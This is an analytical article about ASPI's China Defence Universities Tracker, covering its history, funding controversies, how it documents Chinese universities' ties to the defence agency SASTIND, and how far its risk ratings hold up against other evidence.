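# ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker and its assessment of ties to SASTIND

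## What the Tracker is and who made it

The China Defence Universities Tracker is an online database of Chinese universities, military academies, research institutes and defence companies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) launched it in November 2019. ASPI is a Canberra think tank that the Australian government founded in 2001 and still partly funds. Alex Joske, then an ASPI analyst, led the work. The database compiles public information about each institution's ties to China's armed forces, defence industry and security agencies, and rates most institutions as low, medium, high or very high risk. Those ties include agreements with the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND), China's defence-industry agency.

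A university's profile, such as that of Harbin Institute of Technology, opens with its risk rating and the reasons for it. It then lists the university's defence laboratories, the defence research fields that SASTIND has approved there, its links with arms manufacturers, the sanctions lists that name it, and known cases of espionage or other misconduct. It also gives the university's security credentials, which allow an institution to work on classified weapons projects. The profiles are meant to help foreign universities, companies and governments judge whether their research or resources might end up serving China's military or security agencies, perhaps without their knowledge. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), a page that explains the Tracker's methods and logs each release, says that the Tracker is "not a blacklist" and not a tool for profiling individuals. It also warns that institutions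 missing from the database may still present a risk.

### Military–civil fusion, SASTIND and the Seven Sons

Military–civil fusion is the Chinese Communist Party's policy of linking the civilian and military sectors to build economic and military strength. President Hu Jintao promoted it in 2007. His successor, Xi Jinping, made it a national strategy and personally oversees the commission in charge of it. In *China Defence Universities Tracker*, the report published with the database, Joske (2019) acknowledged that many countries use their universities for military research. He followed the scholar Lorand Laskai in judging the Chinese effort more far-reaching than its American equivalent. But Joske also wrote that barriers remain between the military and the rest of society, and that some universities are much more closely tied to the armed forces than others, which makes grading them useful.

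The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the defence industry through its subordinate agency, SASTIND. Most of the universities SASTIND deals with answer to the Ministry of Education or a provincial government, and SASTIND works with them through co-construction agreements with those authorities. The agreements aim to expand a university's defence research and training, and the name of SASTIND's predecessor, COSTIND, appears on the older ones. In 2019 Joske counted at least 68 universities that SASTIND supervised or that Chinese official sources described as part of the defence system.

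Seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, answer directly to the ministry: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Joske thought it more accurate to call them defence universities than civilian ones, and the spending figures support his view. Harbin Institute of Technology spent 52% of its 2018 research budget, or ¥1.973 billion, on defence research, nearly as much as the Australian defence department's entire science and technology budget. More than 10,000 graduates of the seven universities were joining the defence research sector each year, just under 30% of those who found jobs.

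### From "Picking flowers" to the Tracker

The Tracker grew out of Joske's "Picking flowers, making honey", published in October 2018, which The Wire China's *Alex Joske on China's Influence Operations* (2020) describes as his first report for ASPI. He found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had sent more than 2,500 scientists to train and work at foreign universities between 2007 and 2017, some of them under civilian cover. Joske was only a year or two out of university at the time, but he spoke fluent Chinese and had lived in China for six years. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Alex Joske*, a biographical note, the report "catalysed legislation in the US Congress".

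A foreign university could respond to that report by asking whether a visitor belonged to the PLA. Asking whether they came from a civilian university would be much less informative, because some civilian universities host weapons laboratories under bland English names. Joske argued that many of the worries about the PLA now applied to such universities, as well as to security agencies and arms conglomerates, and that there was little accessible information on any of them. He made the Tracker in response, working through 2019 with Charlie Lyons Jones, Samantha Hoffman, Elsa Kania and Audrey Fritz. Fritz had finished a University of Chicago thesis on universities and military–civil fusion that April. Emily Weinstein fact-checked the Tracker.

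The team worked mainly from Chinese-language material that universities and government agencies had put online, such as graduate employment reports, announcements of new laboratories and notices of clearances awarded. They filled gaps with media reports and foreign government websites. The researchers tried to save every page with the public web archives Wayback Machine or archive.today, and some key Chinese government and university pages did disappear after the launch. ASPI kept the dead links, with a footnote, because in some cases they were the last open evidence of something sensitive, such as a university's clearance level. Where no archived copy survives, readers have to rely on ASPI's account of what the page contained.

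### Versions, and the paywall

Counts of institutions vary widely between accounts, mostly because the database has grown. The totals below come from Joske's report and ASPI's release notes, except the 2021 total, which was calculated by addition.

| Date | Main changes | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Launch | 159: 87 civilian universities, 52 PLA institutions, 8 security or intelligence institutions, 12 defence conglomerates |
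| May 2021 | 15 civilian universities added, existing entries updated | about 174 |
| September 2025 | About 20 institutions added, more than 60 profiles expanded, paywall introduced | more than 180 |
| April 2026 | Section on links with Iran; sanctions data refreshed from nine lists | more than 180 |
| September 2026 | 16 Chinese Academy of Sciences institutes and 8 Hong Kong and Macau universities added | more than 200 |

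In late 2026 ASPI was still giving the number of entities as both "180+" and "200+" on its site. The larger figure is better because ASPI added 24 profiles that September.

The 2025 expansion changed the Tracker's content as well as its size. The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025) announced it on 17 September, under a headline that stressed links with Russia, defence-industry ties and research with both civilian and military uses. The new profiles include research rankings from ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker, a sister database, and corporate data from WireScreen, a commercial intelligence platform. Monthly updates followed in 2026. Those for October and November were largely about partnerships in Pakistan and Central Asia, which suggests that the Tracker is moving away from its original purpose and becoming an ongoing record of Chinese science diplomacy.

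Most of the Tracker now requires a subscription. ASPI gives two reasons on its *Help & Support* pages: the project has to be financially sustainable, and others often republish independent research. Three profiles remain free (Harbin Institute of Technology, Peking University and Shanghai University). Until 2025 anyone, including academics at the university concerned, could compare a profile with its sources, but most of them would now have to pay to do so.

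### Who paid for it

The US State Department supported the Tracker's 2019 launch, as ASPI acknowledges on the Tracker's site. ASPI (2021) listed A$400,576.76 in funding from the US Embassy in Canberra in the 2019–20 financial year for research "including" the Tracker, but did not specify how much was for the Tracker itself.

Two smaller figures also circulate, A$190,000 and US$145,600, and neither is in that list. They probably describe a single grant, since they are equal at about 77 US cents to the Australian dollar, roughly the rate at the turn of 2021. The A$190,000 figure comes from Pearls and Irritations' *Undue influence?* (2020), an article hostile to ASPI on an Australian public-policy website, which gives it as the whole cost of "the ASPI report" that had led the Australian Research Council to query some academics' grants. It is unclear which report this was. The council had pointed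 universities to the Tracker, but the newspaper story that set off the affair concerned the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese scheme for recruiting scientists. ASPI had just published a separate study of such schemes, "Hunting the phoenix", which it introduced in The Strategist's *Turning the spotlight on China’s global effort to recruit scientists* (2020). The money was more likely for that study than for the Tracker, but ASPI's 2019–20 accounts don't settle the question, because the study came out after that financial year ended and work on the Tracker began before it started. Those accounts connect only one sum to the Tracker by name, the A$400,576.76.

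The Australian government is ASPI's main funder. In 2019–20 it provided about two-thirds of ASPI's A$11.4 million revenue, including A$4 million in core funding from the Department of Defence. US government sources provided 12% and defence companies 3%. ASPI's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) lists three US State Department grants, none of which carries the Tracker's name, totalling A$791,575, or 5.5% of that year's A$14.3 million revenue. Australia's Office of National Intelligence paid A$164,800 towards the Critical Technology Tracker, a database whose rankings now appear in the university profiles.

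These shares understate how much ASPI's work on China depended on American money. doc.surf's *Australian Strategic Policy Institute*, a copy of the Wikipedia entry, says American money funded around 70% of that work. This is a weak source for a precise number, but events in 2025 also suggest heavy dependence. When the Trump administration paused State Department grants, ASPI suspended some of its China research, according to Capital Brief's *ASPI suspends China research as Trump’s foreign aid cuts bite*. Saving Seafood (2025), a fishing-industry site relaying a Wall Street Journal report, put the loss at 1.2 million dollars, although it garbled the currency and described the money as foreign aid from USAID. The paywall was introduced about six months later. ASPI does not link it to the lost grants, but they very likely played a part.

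### Does the money shape the findings?

Critics of ASPI say its funding influences its work. The Pearls and Irritations article describes the research as an American-funded instrument that cast suspicion on Australian academics, most of them born in China, and points to arms manufacturers among ASPI's sponsors. Bob Carr, a former Australian foreign minister, has accused the institute of a "one-sided, pro-American view of the world". James Laurenceson, an academic, was milder in an article on the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2024). He wanted a wider range of research institutes and did not want ASPI closed. He also defended his own institute, UTS:ACRI, against suspicion over a past donor, on the ground that the donor's money had stopped in 2016.

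Beijing's objections are blunter. In 2020 the Chinese embassy aired 14 grievances, one of which was widely read as a demand that Canberra stop funding ASPI. *Australian anti-China think tank decried* (Zhao, 2025) reports the foreign ministry's response after an ASPI analyst appealed publicly for American funding to resume. In March 2025 the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that the institute had exposed its own scandal with the appeal. A commentary signed "Xin Ping", which the Australian radio site 2LT reposted that month, attacked the Tracker for listing Chinese universities and itemised ASPI's American grants. ASPI could have misread its sources, but the charge of fabrication fits the Tracker poorly, because much of its evidence comes from what Chinese universities and agencies wrote about themselves, including some pages that someone in China later chose to delete.

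ASPI replies that it publishes its funding and that funders have no say over content. It told an Australian Senate committee that its analysts write in their own names and that it has no institutional views. It describes itself as one of the only think tanks to disclose every source of income. In *ASPI is and will remain independent*, Graham (2025) asked critics for "evidence, not innuendo". He was responding to a newspaper columnist who claimed that ASPI had worked with a previous Australian government to exploit China as a domestic issue, and his article does little to settle whether American grants influenced ASPI's choice of research.

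The closest thing to an outside assessment of ASPI is the review of government funding for strategic policy research that the former diplomat Peter Varghese delivered in July 2024. Knott reported speculation in *China-hawk think tank fears cuts* (2024) that the government wanted the review partly to rein ASPI in. In *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work*, Varghese (2024) praised ASPI's research on the Uyghurs as a "textbook example of the sophisticated use of open sources". He was much more critical of what he called "op-ed overreach" by its previous executive director, whose columns, he found, too often rested on personal opinion and strayed into partisan commentary. He blamed ASPI's council for letting it continue. Varghese recommended ending government funding for the institute's Washington office and advised extra caution over foreign government money,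 but did not propose banning it. He also called it dangerous to shut a think tank because a government dislikes its analysis. The former director responded in Defense.info's *The "Kill-ASPI" Review for the Australian Labour Government* (2025), accepting the word "piquant" for the columns but arguing that most of the recommendations would constrain think tanks.

Varghese's assessment of ASPI does not cover the Tracker, so its praise and criticism do not directly apply to it. Funders' influence was probably greatest over which topics ASPI studied. The State Department paid for research on Chinese institutions' military ties, ASPI produced it, and some of the work stopped when the grants did. ASPI expanded the Tracker after the freeze and kept its basic approach, which gives little support to the claim that the money also changed what individual profiles contain. Subscriptions, however, give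 ASPI an incentive to issue more warnings, since customers who pay for warnings may not renew if they receive few.

There is some evidence of error in ASPI's work, though it is thinner than the argument over motive. Pearls and Irritations reported that ASPI and Joske had to apologise publicly over an academic who had no links to any Chinese government research programme. At a Senate hearing in October 2020, the research council's chief executive, Sue Thomas, was asked whether ASPI had ever got the wrong university, person or country, and recalled "one instance". Australia's leading research universities had by then written to the council with serious misgivings about the accuracy of ASPI's work. Their misgivings deserve weight, particularly because the universities had to act on the material. Still, the one specific mistake concerned a person, and the Tracker profiles institutions. An error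 about a laboratory, agreement or clearance would be more direct evidence against the database, but the dead links and the paywall have made such errors harder for outsiders to find.

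## How the Tracker establishes ties to SASTIND

The Tracker's most direct evidence of a tie to SASTIND is a co-construction agreement. The Tracker also records defence laboratories, designated defence research areas and security credentials, which all still have entries in ASPI's *Glossary* for the database.

### What a co-construction agreement does

Co-construction is an ordinary practice in Chinese higher education and need not involve defence. According to the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech), its co-construction agreement in Guangdong set the university's tasks for the next five to ten years and committed the Shenzhen city government to eight kinds of support. Hunan University of Science and Technology has an agreement with SASTIND, but it also has a civilian sponsor. The province now co-constructs the university with the Ministry of Natural Resources, according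 to a Hunan Daily report carried by the investment site Webull.

Under SASTIND's agreements, too, the ministry, province or, occasionally, city that signs with it continues to run the university. English accounts can obscure this. Chinese media reported in September 2018 that SASTIND and Shandong province were co-constructing Shandong University of Technology. Eight months later, China Daily's *Shandong University of Technology* (2019) stated that the two had "jointly" founded it in 1956, which is almost certainly a mistranslation, as SASTIND did not exist until decades later.

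In Joske's account, SASTIND helps the university set up defence laboratories, funds defence-related research areas and helps it take part in military projects. In return, SASTIND expects the university to do more defence research and training and to work more closely with arms manufacturers. The ministry above SASTIND also collected statistics on co-constructed universities, at least for 2008 and 2010. Joske relied on news reports and university announcements for these terms and does not quote a signed agreement, so it is unclear what happens to a university that does little of what SASTIND wants.

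Access to projects doesn't mean automatic funding. Beijing Institute of Technology's *国防科工局科研项目* (2022), a guide to SASTIND research projects for the university's staff, sets out the procedure:

1. SASTIND asks for suggestions and then publishes a call for proposals.
2. A researcher writes a proposal. The university checks the budget and paperwork and submits it.
3. SASTIND has the proposal assessed and chooses the winners.
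4. The winners agree a detailed task statement and report each year. At the end they face a financial audit and technical tests.

The programmes range from explosives and propellants to civil spaceflight and reprocessing spent nuclear fuel. So even at one of the Seven Sons, researchers apply for SASTIND money one project at a time, and some of it funds civilian work.

### Counting the agreements

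Joske found 101 agreements since 1999, covering 61 universities. SASTIND or its predecessor signed 57 of the agreements in the five years before the report, including at least 38 in 2016.

China's 13th Five-Year Plan began in 2016. That July, Jilin University announced that it had joined the list of universities co-constructed for the plan period, and a notice in August gave totals of 16 universities shared with the Ministry of Education and 25 with local governments. The agreements therefore seem to come in rounds, and some of those in the 2016 surge were probably renewals. Joske still thought the surge might be the largest effort to bring universities into defence research since China's economic reforms began, because it covered as many as 53 universities.

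The list includes Peking, Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities and much less famous provincial institutions such as Heilongjiang Institute of Technology. Many universities probably wanted to be on it. China's industry ministry warned in a 2016 development plan for the Seven Sons, *部属高校教育事业发展规划（2016-2020年）*, that other strong universities were moving into defence work and that competition was growing.

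Nine of the 61 universities also have defence conglomerates as supervising bodies. For example, the aircraft manufacturer AVIC supervises Shenyang Aerospace University, and China National Nuclear Corporation supervises the University of South China. A company that makes weapons and hires graduates is likely to have a more specific interest in a university's work than a government agency with ties to dozens of universities.

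Adding the Seven Sons to the 61 gives the report's total of 68. One of Joske's endnotes refers to 69 universities where the text has 61. This looks like a slip, since the appendix lists 61.

### Defence laboratories

The Tracker mainly catalogues three types of defence laboratory. The 2019 counts below are Joske's, and the 2015 figures come from the Chinese government plan for the Seven Sons.

| Type | Overseen by | At civilian universities, 2019 | At the Seven Sons, end of 2015 | Common English name |
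|---|---|---|---|---|
| National defence science and technology key laboratory | PLA and SASTIND | 39 | 21 | National key laboratory |
| National defence key discipline laboratory | SASTIND | 36 | 19 | "Fundamental science" laboratory |
| Ministry of Education national defence key laboratory | Ministry of Education | 53 | no figure | Ministry of Education laboratory, sometimes "B-category" |

The three counts add up to 128, but the report's total is more than 160. Joske does not account for the difference.

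National defence science and technology key laboratories have the most money and prestige. Northwestern Polytechnical University's drone laboratory had received over ¥420 million since 2001. China had 74 of these laboratories by 2009, and those outside the universities belonged to arms companies and PLA units. Key discipline laboratories rank lower and date from about 2007.

If the 2015 and 2019 counts are comparable, the Seven Sons had more than half of the university laboratories that SASTIND oversees or helps to oversee. All other universities together had about 35. The Ministry of Education's laboratories are spread more widely, across 32 universities. They are good evidence that a university does defence research, but SASTIND does not approve them, so they are weak evidence of a tie to SASTIND.

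Much of the Tracker's work involves matching laboratories' English names to Chinese names that are more explicit about defence. Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University jointly run a "National Key Laboratory of Science and Technology on Micro/Nano Fabrication", a name that doesn't suggest defence work. Joske writes that the PLA established it in 1996, but his endnote cites an article that credits COSTIND. Either origin would make it a defence laboratory, but only COSTIND's role would be evidence of a tie to SASTIND. Wuhan University's main list of laboratories omits one for aerospace information security, but Joske found its full title, which includes the words "National Defence", on another page of the university's website.

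The bland names are not always an attempt to hide something. *Key Laboratories*, an English page from Beijing Institute of Technology, has the heading "National Defense Key Discipline Laboratory of Military Vehicle Power System" but calls the same place a "fundamental science" laboratory in the text underneath, so the term is evidently a standard label there.

### Designated defence research areas

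SASTIND approves designated defence research areas after universities apply for them. These areas range from armament technology to fields as broad as materials science. The Tracker identified more than 400, of which SASTIND had approved at least 280 since 2015, at 53 universities. Approval is often an early step towards something larger, such as a laboratory. Shenyang Ligong University, which has roots in the arms industry, described its areas as "a precursor and foundation" for applying to set up a key discipline laboratory.

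The money for each area is modest. In 2018 Shenyang Aerospace University expected ¥35 million for five areas, or ¥7 million each, which is less than half a percent of what Harbin Institute of Technology spent on defence research that year. During 2006–2010 Northwestern Polytechnical University received about ¥2.9 million for each of its 34 areas, and Harbin Institute of Technology about ¥2.8 million for each of its 47. Joske suggested that funding had doubled if the later figure was representative, which is doubtful because he was comparing what one small university expected with what two of the largest defence universities had actually received.

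The names of research areas can also mislead a foreign partner. ASPI's *Control science and engineering*, one of the Tracker's lists by subject, puts Hunan University and Shenzhen University alongside the Rocket Force University of Engineering and China North Industries Group, an arms manufacturer. Control engineers work on both missile guidance and factory robots. A shared subject is therefore a reason to look at what a particular group does, but it does not show that the group does military work.

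Jilin University reported in 2016 that SASTIND aimed, by 2020, to support five to eight research areas and establish one or two defence laboratories at each university it co-constructed. Joske wrote in 2019 that this had not happened and probably would not happen in full. He was also unsure whether the targets applied to universities whose agreements came later.

His counts suggest that SASTIND was closer to its target for research areas than to its target for laboratories. The 280 recent approvals averaged just over five for each of the 53 universities that received them, at the bottom of the target range. One new laboratory at each of 53 universities would have meant 53 new laboratories, but he could find only 36 key discipline laboratories, old and new. Unless SASTIND was counting other types of laboratory, it was far behind with a year to go. It is unclear how much it caught up in 2020.

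### Security credentials

Security credentials come in three tiers, which correspond roughly to top secret, secret and confidential. SASTIND oversees them jointly with China's state secrets agency and the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. To qualify, a university must meet standards for managing classified research and the people who do it. Many PLA procurement notices require bidders to hold credentials, so a university that wants military contracts has good reason to get them.

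More than 150 universities had security credentials by November 2017. The Tracker identified eight with top-secret credentials. Joske writes that all of the Seven Sons have credentials at that level, so only one of the eight is outside that group.

The larger number is more than twice the 68 universities that SASTIND co-constructs or that belong to the Seven Sons, which means many universities must have credentials without an agreement. It also exceeds the 87 civilian universities in the Tracker at its launch, so more than 60 universities with permission to do classified weapons work were missing from the database. That is a good reason to take ASPI's warning about unlisted institutions seriously.

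Joske treats a university's credentials as a sign of its involvement in defence projects and of how sensitive the work is. This is reasonable for the top tier, which few universities hold, but less convincing for the lowest, since a university could obtain a clearance to bid for contracts and then win very few.

### The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China

Joske's main example outside the Seven Sons is the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC), in Chengdu. Since 2000, the Ministry of Education has signed three agreements with SASTIND or its predecessor about the university. In 2006, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the country's leading manufacturer of military electronics, became a co-supervisor of UESTC. CETC agreed to support the university's management and reforms, its role in major research projects, new laboratories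 and staff exchanges.

UESTC's other indicators are also strong. It had at least seven defence laboratories and 10 designated defence research areas, in fields including anti-jamming technology and radar-absorbing materials. It ran one of the laboratories with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. About 30% of its research spending in 2015 went on defence, and 16.4% of its 2017 graduates who found jobs were working in the defence sector.

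Joske concludes that UESTC has more in common with the Seven Sons than with a typical Chinese university, although its spending and graduate employment were each only a little over half the Seven Sons' level.

UESTC's defence role predates the agreements. The Communist Party's Central Committee named it one of seven "defence industry academies" in 1961, almost 40 years before the first agreement. For a university with that history, an agreement mostly confirms an existing defence role, though for one new to the field it may be only a plan.

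UESTC's research areas are probably more informative to its foreign partners than the agreements. In 2016 the university opened a joint college with the University of Glasgow that offers electronics degrees, and it has run a fibre-optics research centre with the University of New South Wales. Electronics and optics are both among UESTC's defence research areas. This overlap doesn't show that either partnership helped the PLA, but the partners can use it to decide which of their projects to check first.

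### Does SASTIND supervise these universities?

Joske's appendix is titled "Universities supervised by SASTIND", which overstates SASTIND's role at the 61 universities it lists. SASTIND supervises some of their laboratories and the projects it pays for, while other authorities run the universities themselves. The Seven Sons also have co-construction agreements, with provinces as the outside partners. The industry ministry told them in its 2016 plan to use these agreements to seek local funding, and it would be odd to conclude from such agreements that the provinces supervise them.

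Direct control of a university goes much further than the co-construction agreements. COSTIND used to run its own group of universities, and its *国防科工委关于所属高校“一提三优”工程的实施意见* (2006) gave them instructions on undergraduate teaching, postgraduate education and Communist Party work. COSTIND also graded them, and its *国防科工委所属高校办学水平提升工程评价方案（试行）* awards up to 14 points for the student-teacher ratio and up to six for general campus management. In 2016, the industry ministry planned to review the Seven Sons every five years and link the results to the appraisal of their leaders. Joske describes no such powers for SASTIND under the co-construction agreements.

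The amount of defence work also differs. The Seven Sons spent ¥13.79 billion on research in 2016, and about half of their research spending goes to defence. At Beihang University the share is roughly 60%. The ministry reported that nearly 60,000 Seven Sons graduates went into the defence system in 2011–2015, about 35% of those who went straight into work. Joske's later figure of just under 30% may reflect a narrower definition rather than a decline. For the other 61 universities, having an agreement does not show how much defence work they do. Universities as different as Peking University and Shenyang Ligong University both have one.

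An agreement shows that SASTIND and the authority in charge of a university have agreed to build up defence work there. It doesn't show how much defence work the university does or which departments do it, but it is a sound reason for a foreign university to ask more questions. A designated research area narrows those questions to a field, and a defence laboratory to a particular group of people.

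Linking an individual to SASTIND or the defence industry requires evidence about that person. For example, CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment*, a translated document from a Georgetown University research centre, lists You Zheng as a vice-president of Tsinghua and a member of SASTIND's science and technology committee. His committee seat is a personal tie that his colleagues do not gain through Tsinghua's agreement.

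Some students also have personal ties. The rules in Harbin Institute of Technology's *国防科技奖学金管理办法* provide for 2,000 national defence scholarships a year, worth ¥10,000 per academic year. Each recipient signs an agreement with a university and a defence employer. According to Joske, they must then work for that employer for five years. A visiting student with one of these scholarships has a much clearer link to the defence industry than a classmate without one.

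Even employment at one of the Seven Sons does not show that an academic has done defence work. A Chinese study that Joske cites estimated that more than half of their academics had taken part in defence projects, which could still leave thousands who had not. One way to tell them apart is to search Chinese corporate records for joint ventures that connect particular academics and laboratories to defence conglomerates, as C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates security threats, did for its *OpenGates Brief* (2021). This takes more work than looking up a university in the Tracker, and it will miss academics whose defence work never involves a company.

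## How the evidence becomes a risk rating

ASPI grades institutions by how close they are to China's military and security agencies. It has published the main kinds of evidence behind the grades, but not how it combines them.

### The matrix

For each institution, ASPI fills in a table of risk factors, which it calls a matrix, and calculates the rating from it. ASPI names five factors:

- the number of defence research areas
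- the number of defence laboratories
- the level of partnership with the defence industry
- the type of government agency that supervises the institution
- known espionage or other alleged misconduct.

ASPI also uses "similar factors", which it does not list. These evidently include security credentials, which ASPI cites when explaining the ratings in all three free profiles.

Some of the factors overlap. ASPI's profiles list SASTIND as a supervising agency of universities that have co-construction agreements, and those agreements also help universities gain research areas and laboratories. If the matrix just adds up points, one relationship with SASTIND could count three times.

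ASPI has not published the weights or the cut-offs between grades, and it asks readers to contact it for more about the matrix. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce a rating. A university can dispute the reasons given in its profile, but it can't tell whether a correction would change its grade. A subscriber could estimate the weights by comparing many profiles, but other readers have almost no grades to compare, since ASPI's public table showed them for only three of its 186 entries in 2026.

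ASPI also adds factors case by case. It exempts the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes from the ratings, so a missing rating does not mean low risk. ASPI gives no reason for the exemption, which covers a large part of Chinese science, since the academy has more than 140 institutes. The Tracker had profiles of 26 of them by September 2026.

### The 2019 ratings

Joske gave a breakdown of the ratings when the Tracker was launched, with medium and low combined.

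| Type of institution | Very high | High | Medium or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA institutions | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Security or intelligence institutions | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence conglomerates | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian universities, including the Seven Sons | 20 | 23 | 44 |
| Total | 92 | 23 | 44 |

ASPI gave its very high risk rating to 20 Chinese civilian universities, 60 military and security institutions, and 12 companies. A common mistake is to report all 92 as universities, but the total would be 80 even if every military and security institution counted as one. Times Higher Education's *Warning over collaboration risk Chinese universities* made a different mistake, describing the 61 universities with SASTIND agreements as "subordinate" to the agency.

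Every institution outside the civilian group received the highest risk rating. This includes the PLA's Air Force Xi'an Flight Academy, which trains fighter pilots and, according to the Tracker, does little scientific research. Belonging to the PLA therefore seems to be enough for the highest rating, and in practice the scale only distinguishes among civilian universities.

### Did a tie to SASTIND decide the grade?

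According to one of Joske's endnotes, the Tracker includes all the universities with SASTIND agreements, as well as the Seven Sons. Together these make 68 universities, but ASPI rated only 43 civilian universities high or very high. At least 25 of the 68 must therefore have been rated medium or low, so a tie to SASTIND was not enough for a high rating.

A tie to SASTIND also would not have helped much in sorting the universities, because about 78% of the civilian universities in the database had one, including at least 25 of the 44 in the lower grades.

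Joske's team recorded that SASTIND and Anhui province had agreed in January 2019 to develop Anhui University, and expected the university's defence role to grow. But its entry listed no defence laboratories or designated research areas. A university like this would score on supervision but on little else in the matrix.

### Three profiles compared

The table below compares the three free profiles: *Harbin Institute of Technology*, *Peking University* and *Shanghai University*.

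| | Harbin Institute of Technology | Peking University | Shanghai University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Very high | High | High |
| Security credentials | Top secret | Secret | Secret |
| Defence laboratories | 10 | 4 | None listed |
| Designated defence research areas | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Tie to SASTIND | Run by its parent ministry | Agreements in 2012 and 2016 | Agreement in 2016 |
| Graduates entering defence, 2023 | Over 20% of 340 with signed contracts, Shenzhen campus only | Over 4% of undergraduates who found work | 0.31% |
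| Other reasons for the rating | Sanctions, industry ties, economic espionage | Industry ties, nuclear weapons programme | Territorial claims at sea |

Harbin's higher grade is easy to understand because it leads on every measure in the table. The grade shared by Peking University and Shanghai University is harder to explain. Peking has four defence laboratories and, since 2017, a joint centre with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. The centre's founding director is credited with developing China's first neutron bomb. Shanghai has nothing comparable, although it works with several arms manufacturers and in 2024 set up research centres with partners including the arms company Norinco.

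ASPI rated Shanghai University high risk partly for its "strong links to China's territorial ambitions" in the South and East China seas. The university has developed 15 models of uncrewed boat, some of which Chinese maritime agencies use. One surveyed waters around the disputed Paracel and Spratly islands in 2013. ASPI argues in *Shanghai University’s uncrewed vessels support China’s maritime push*, published in The Strategist, that the boats' scientific missions improve China's knowledge of contested waters and its ability to project power there.

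This addition changes what the scale measures. A survey that supports a territorial claim may serve the Chinese state without bringing the university closer to the PLA. In ASPI's defence, the ratings were never purely about the armed forces. Joske also meant them to capture risks to human rights and to Australia's interests, and ASPI's current definition includes China's "other strategic goals". *How China's military–civil fusion policy ties into its push for world-class universities* (2021), published in The Strategist when ASPI added 15 universities, began with two universities whose speech- and face-recognition research it linked to the repression of ethnic minorities.

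The boats are a good reason for a marine robotics laboratory to be careful with Shanghai University, but they matter much less to the Vancouver Film School, which also has a joint school there. A separate warning about territorial disputes would serve both partners better than a higher overall rating. ASPI discloses the extra factor but has no published rule for which political issues count or how far they can raise a rating, so readers cannot tell whether Shanghai University would otherwise be rated medium.

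Harbin's profile shows a problem with counting research areas. The university used to have 47, but SASTIND and its parent ministry now cap each of 53 universities at 10. ASPI writes that the old categories were retired by 2020, and also that Harbin regrouped all 47 fields in 2024 without cutting any. On either account, the count fell by almost four-fifths without a matching fall in defence work. If the matrix still counts areas the same way, it now understates the gap between the largest defence universities and the rest.

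### The 2025 revisions

The Strategist reported that ASPI revised ratings "throughout the tracker" in September 2025. ASPI's reason was that dozens of leading universities had deepened their research partnerships with state-owned arms manufacturers. This suggests that most of the changes were upward, but ASPI's announcement did not list them or give the new distribution of ratings. A university whose rating changed would need its old profile to find out what new evidence, if any, led to the change.

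The release notes for June to November 2026 record many new partnerships and research centres but no changes of grade. They also record four additions to the lists of defence laboratories, at Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. All four were almost certainly already in the top grade, so the additions could not have raised their ratings.

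### Espionage cases

Joske found at least 15 civilian universities that had links to espionage or export violations, or that the US government had named as aliases for China's nuclear weapons programme. He concluded that institutions with strong military and security ties were disproportionately involved. Harbin Engineering University had links to five cases, including the theft of missile technology from Russia.

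These cases cannot independently confirm the ratings, because ASPI uses them to set the ratings. A proper test would be to remove misconduct from the matrix, recalculate the ratings and see whether they predicted later cases. Nobody outside ASPI can run this test without the weights.

The Seven Sons allow a rough comparison that avoids the problem, since they are defined by the ministry that runs them, not by their record of misconduct. Joske found espionage or export cases at 15 universities, including four of the seven. The remaining 11 or so are among the other 80 civilian universities in the Tracker, a rate of about 14%. The large difference supports his conclusion, although seven is a small group and investigators probably watch these universities more closely.

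Some cases are also stronger evidence about a university than others. US prosecutors alleged that an executive at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics invited a GE Aviation engineer to lecture there, then introduced him to an intelligence officer who used a false name. The officer later asked for proprietary information about jet-engine fan blades. In that account, someone at the university actively helped an intelligence operation. One of the cases in Harbin Institute of Technology's profile dates from 1979, when a Boeing engineer posted flight-stress manuals to a professor there. That case is relevant, but it should count for much less in a current rating. ASPI does not explain whether the matrix accounts for a case's age or distinguishes allegations from convictions.

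Using sanctions as evidence creates a similar difficulty. ASPI gives Harbin's presence on sanctions lists as a reason for the university's rating. If a government consulted the Tracker before listing a university, ASPI could then count that listing as further evidence of risk.

### Graduate jobs and military AI contracts

Two studies from Georgetown's CSET provide better checks. One, *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*, examined 2019 employment data from 45 elite universities. State-owned defence companies had directly hired about 6,000 graduates from 29 of them, three-quarters of them from the Seven Sons. If all seven were among the 29, they supplied an average of more than 600 graduates each, compared with about 70 from each of the other 22.

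This is good support for putting the Seven Sons in the top grade. It is less useful for deciding where to draw the line between high and medium, especially as CSET found that the vast majority of civilian universities had at least some connection to the defence industry. The check is not fully independent, because the Tracker's researchers also used universities' graduate employment reports.

A more demanding test comes from McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a subset by hand. They then looked up the 51 universities that had won at least two contracts in the Tracker, as it stood before the 2025 revisions:

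- 29 had a high or very high rating
- 14 had a medium or low rating
- 8 were missing from the Tracker.

A foreign university that checked only for the top two grades would have missed 22 of the 51, or 43%. Beijing Jiaotong University, which ASPI rated medium, won seven contracts, as many as Tsinghua, which ASPI rated very high. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated low, won five, including one for software to help uncrewed vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, one of the eight missing universities, won three, including one for navigation hardware for swarms.

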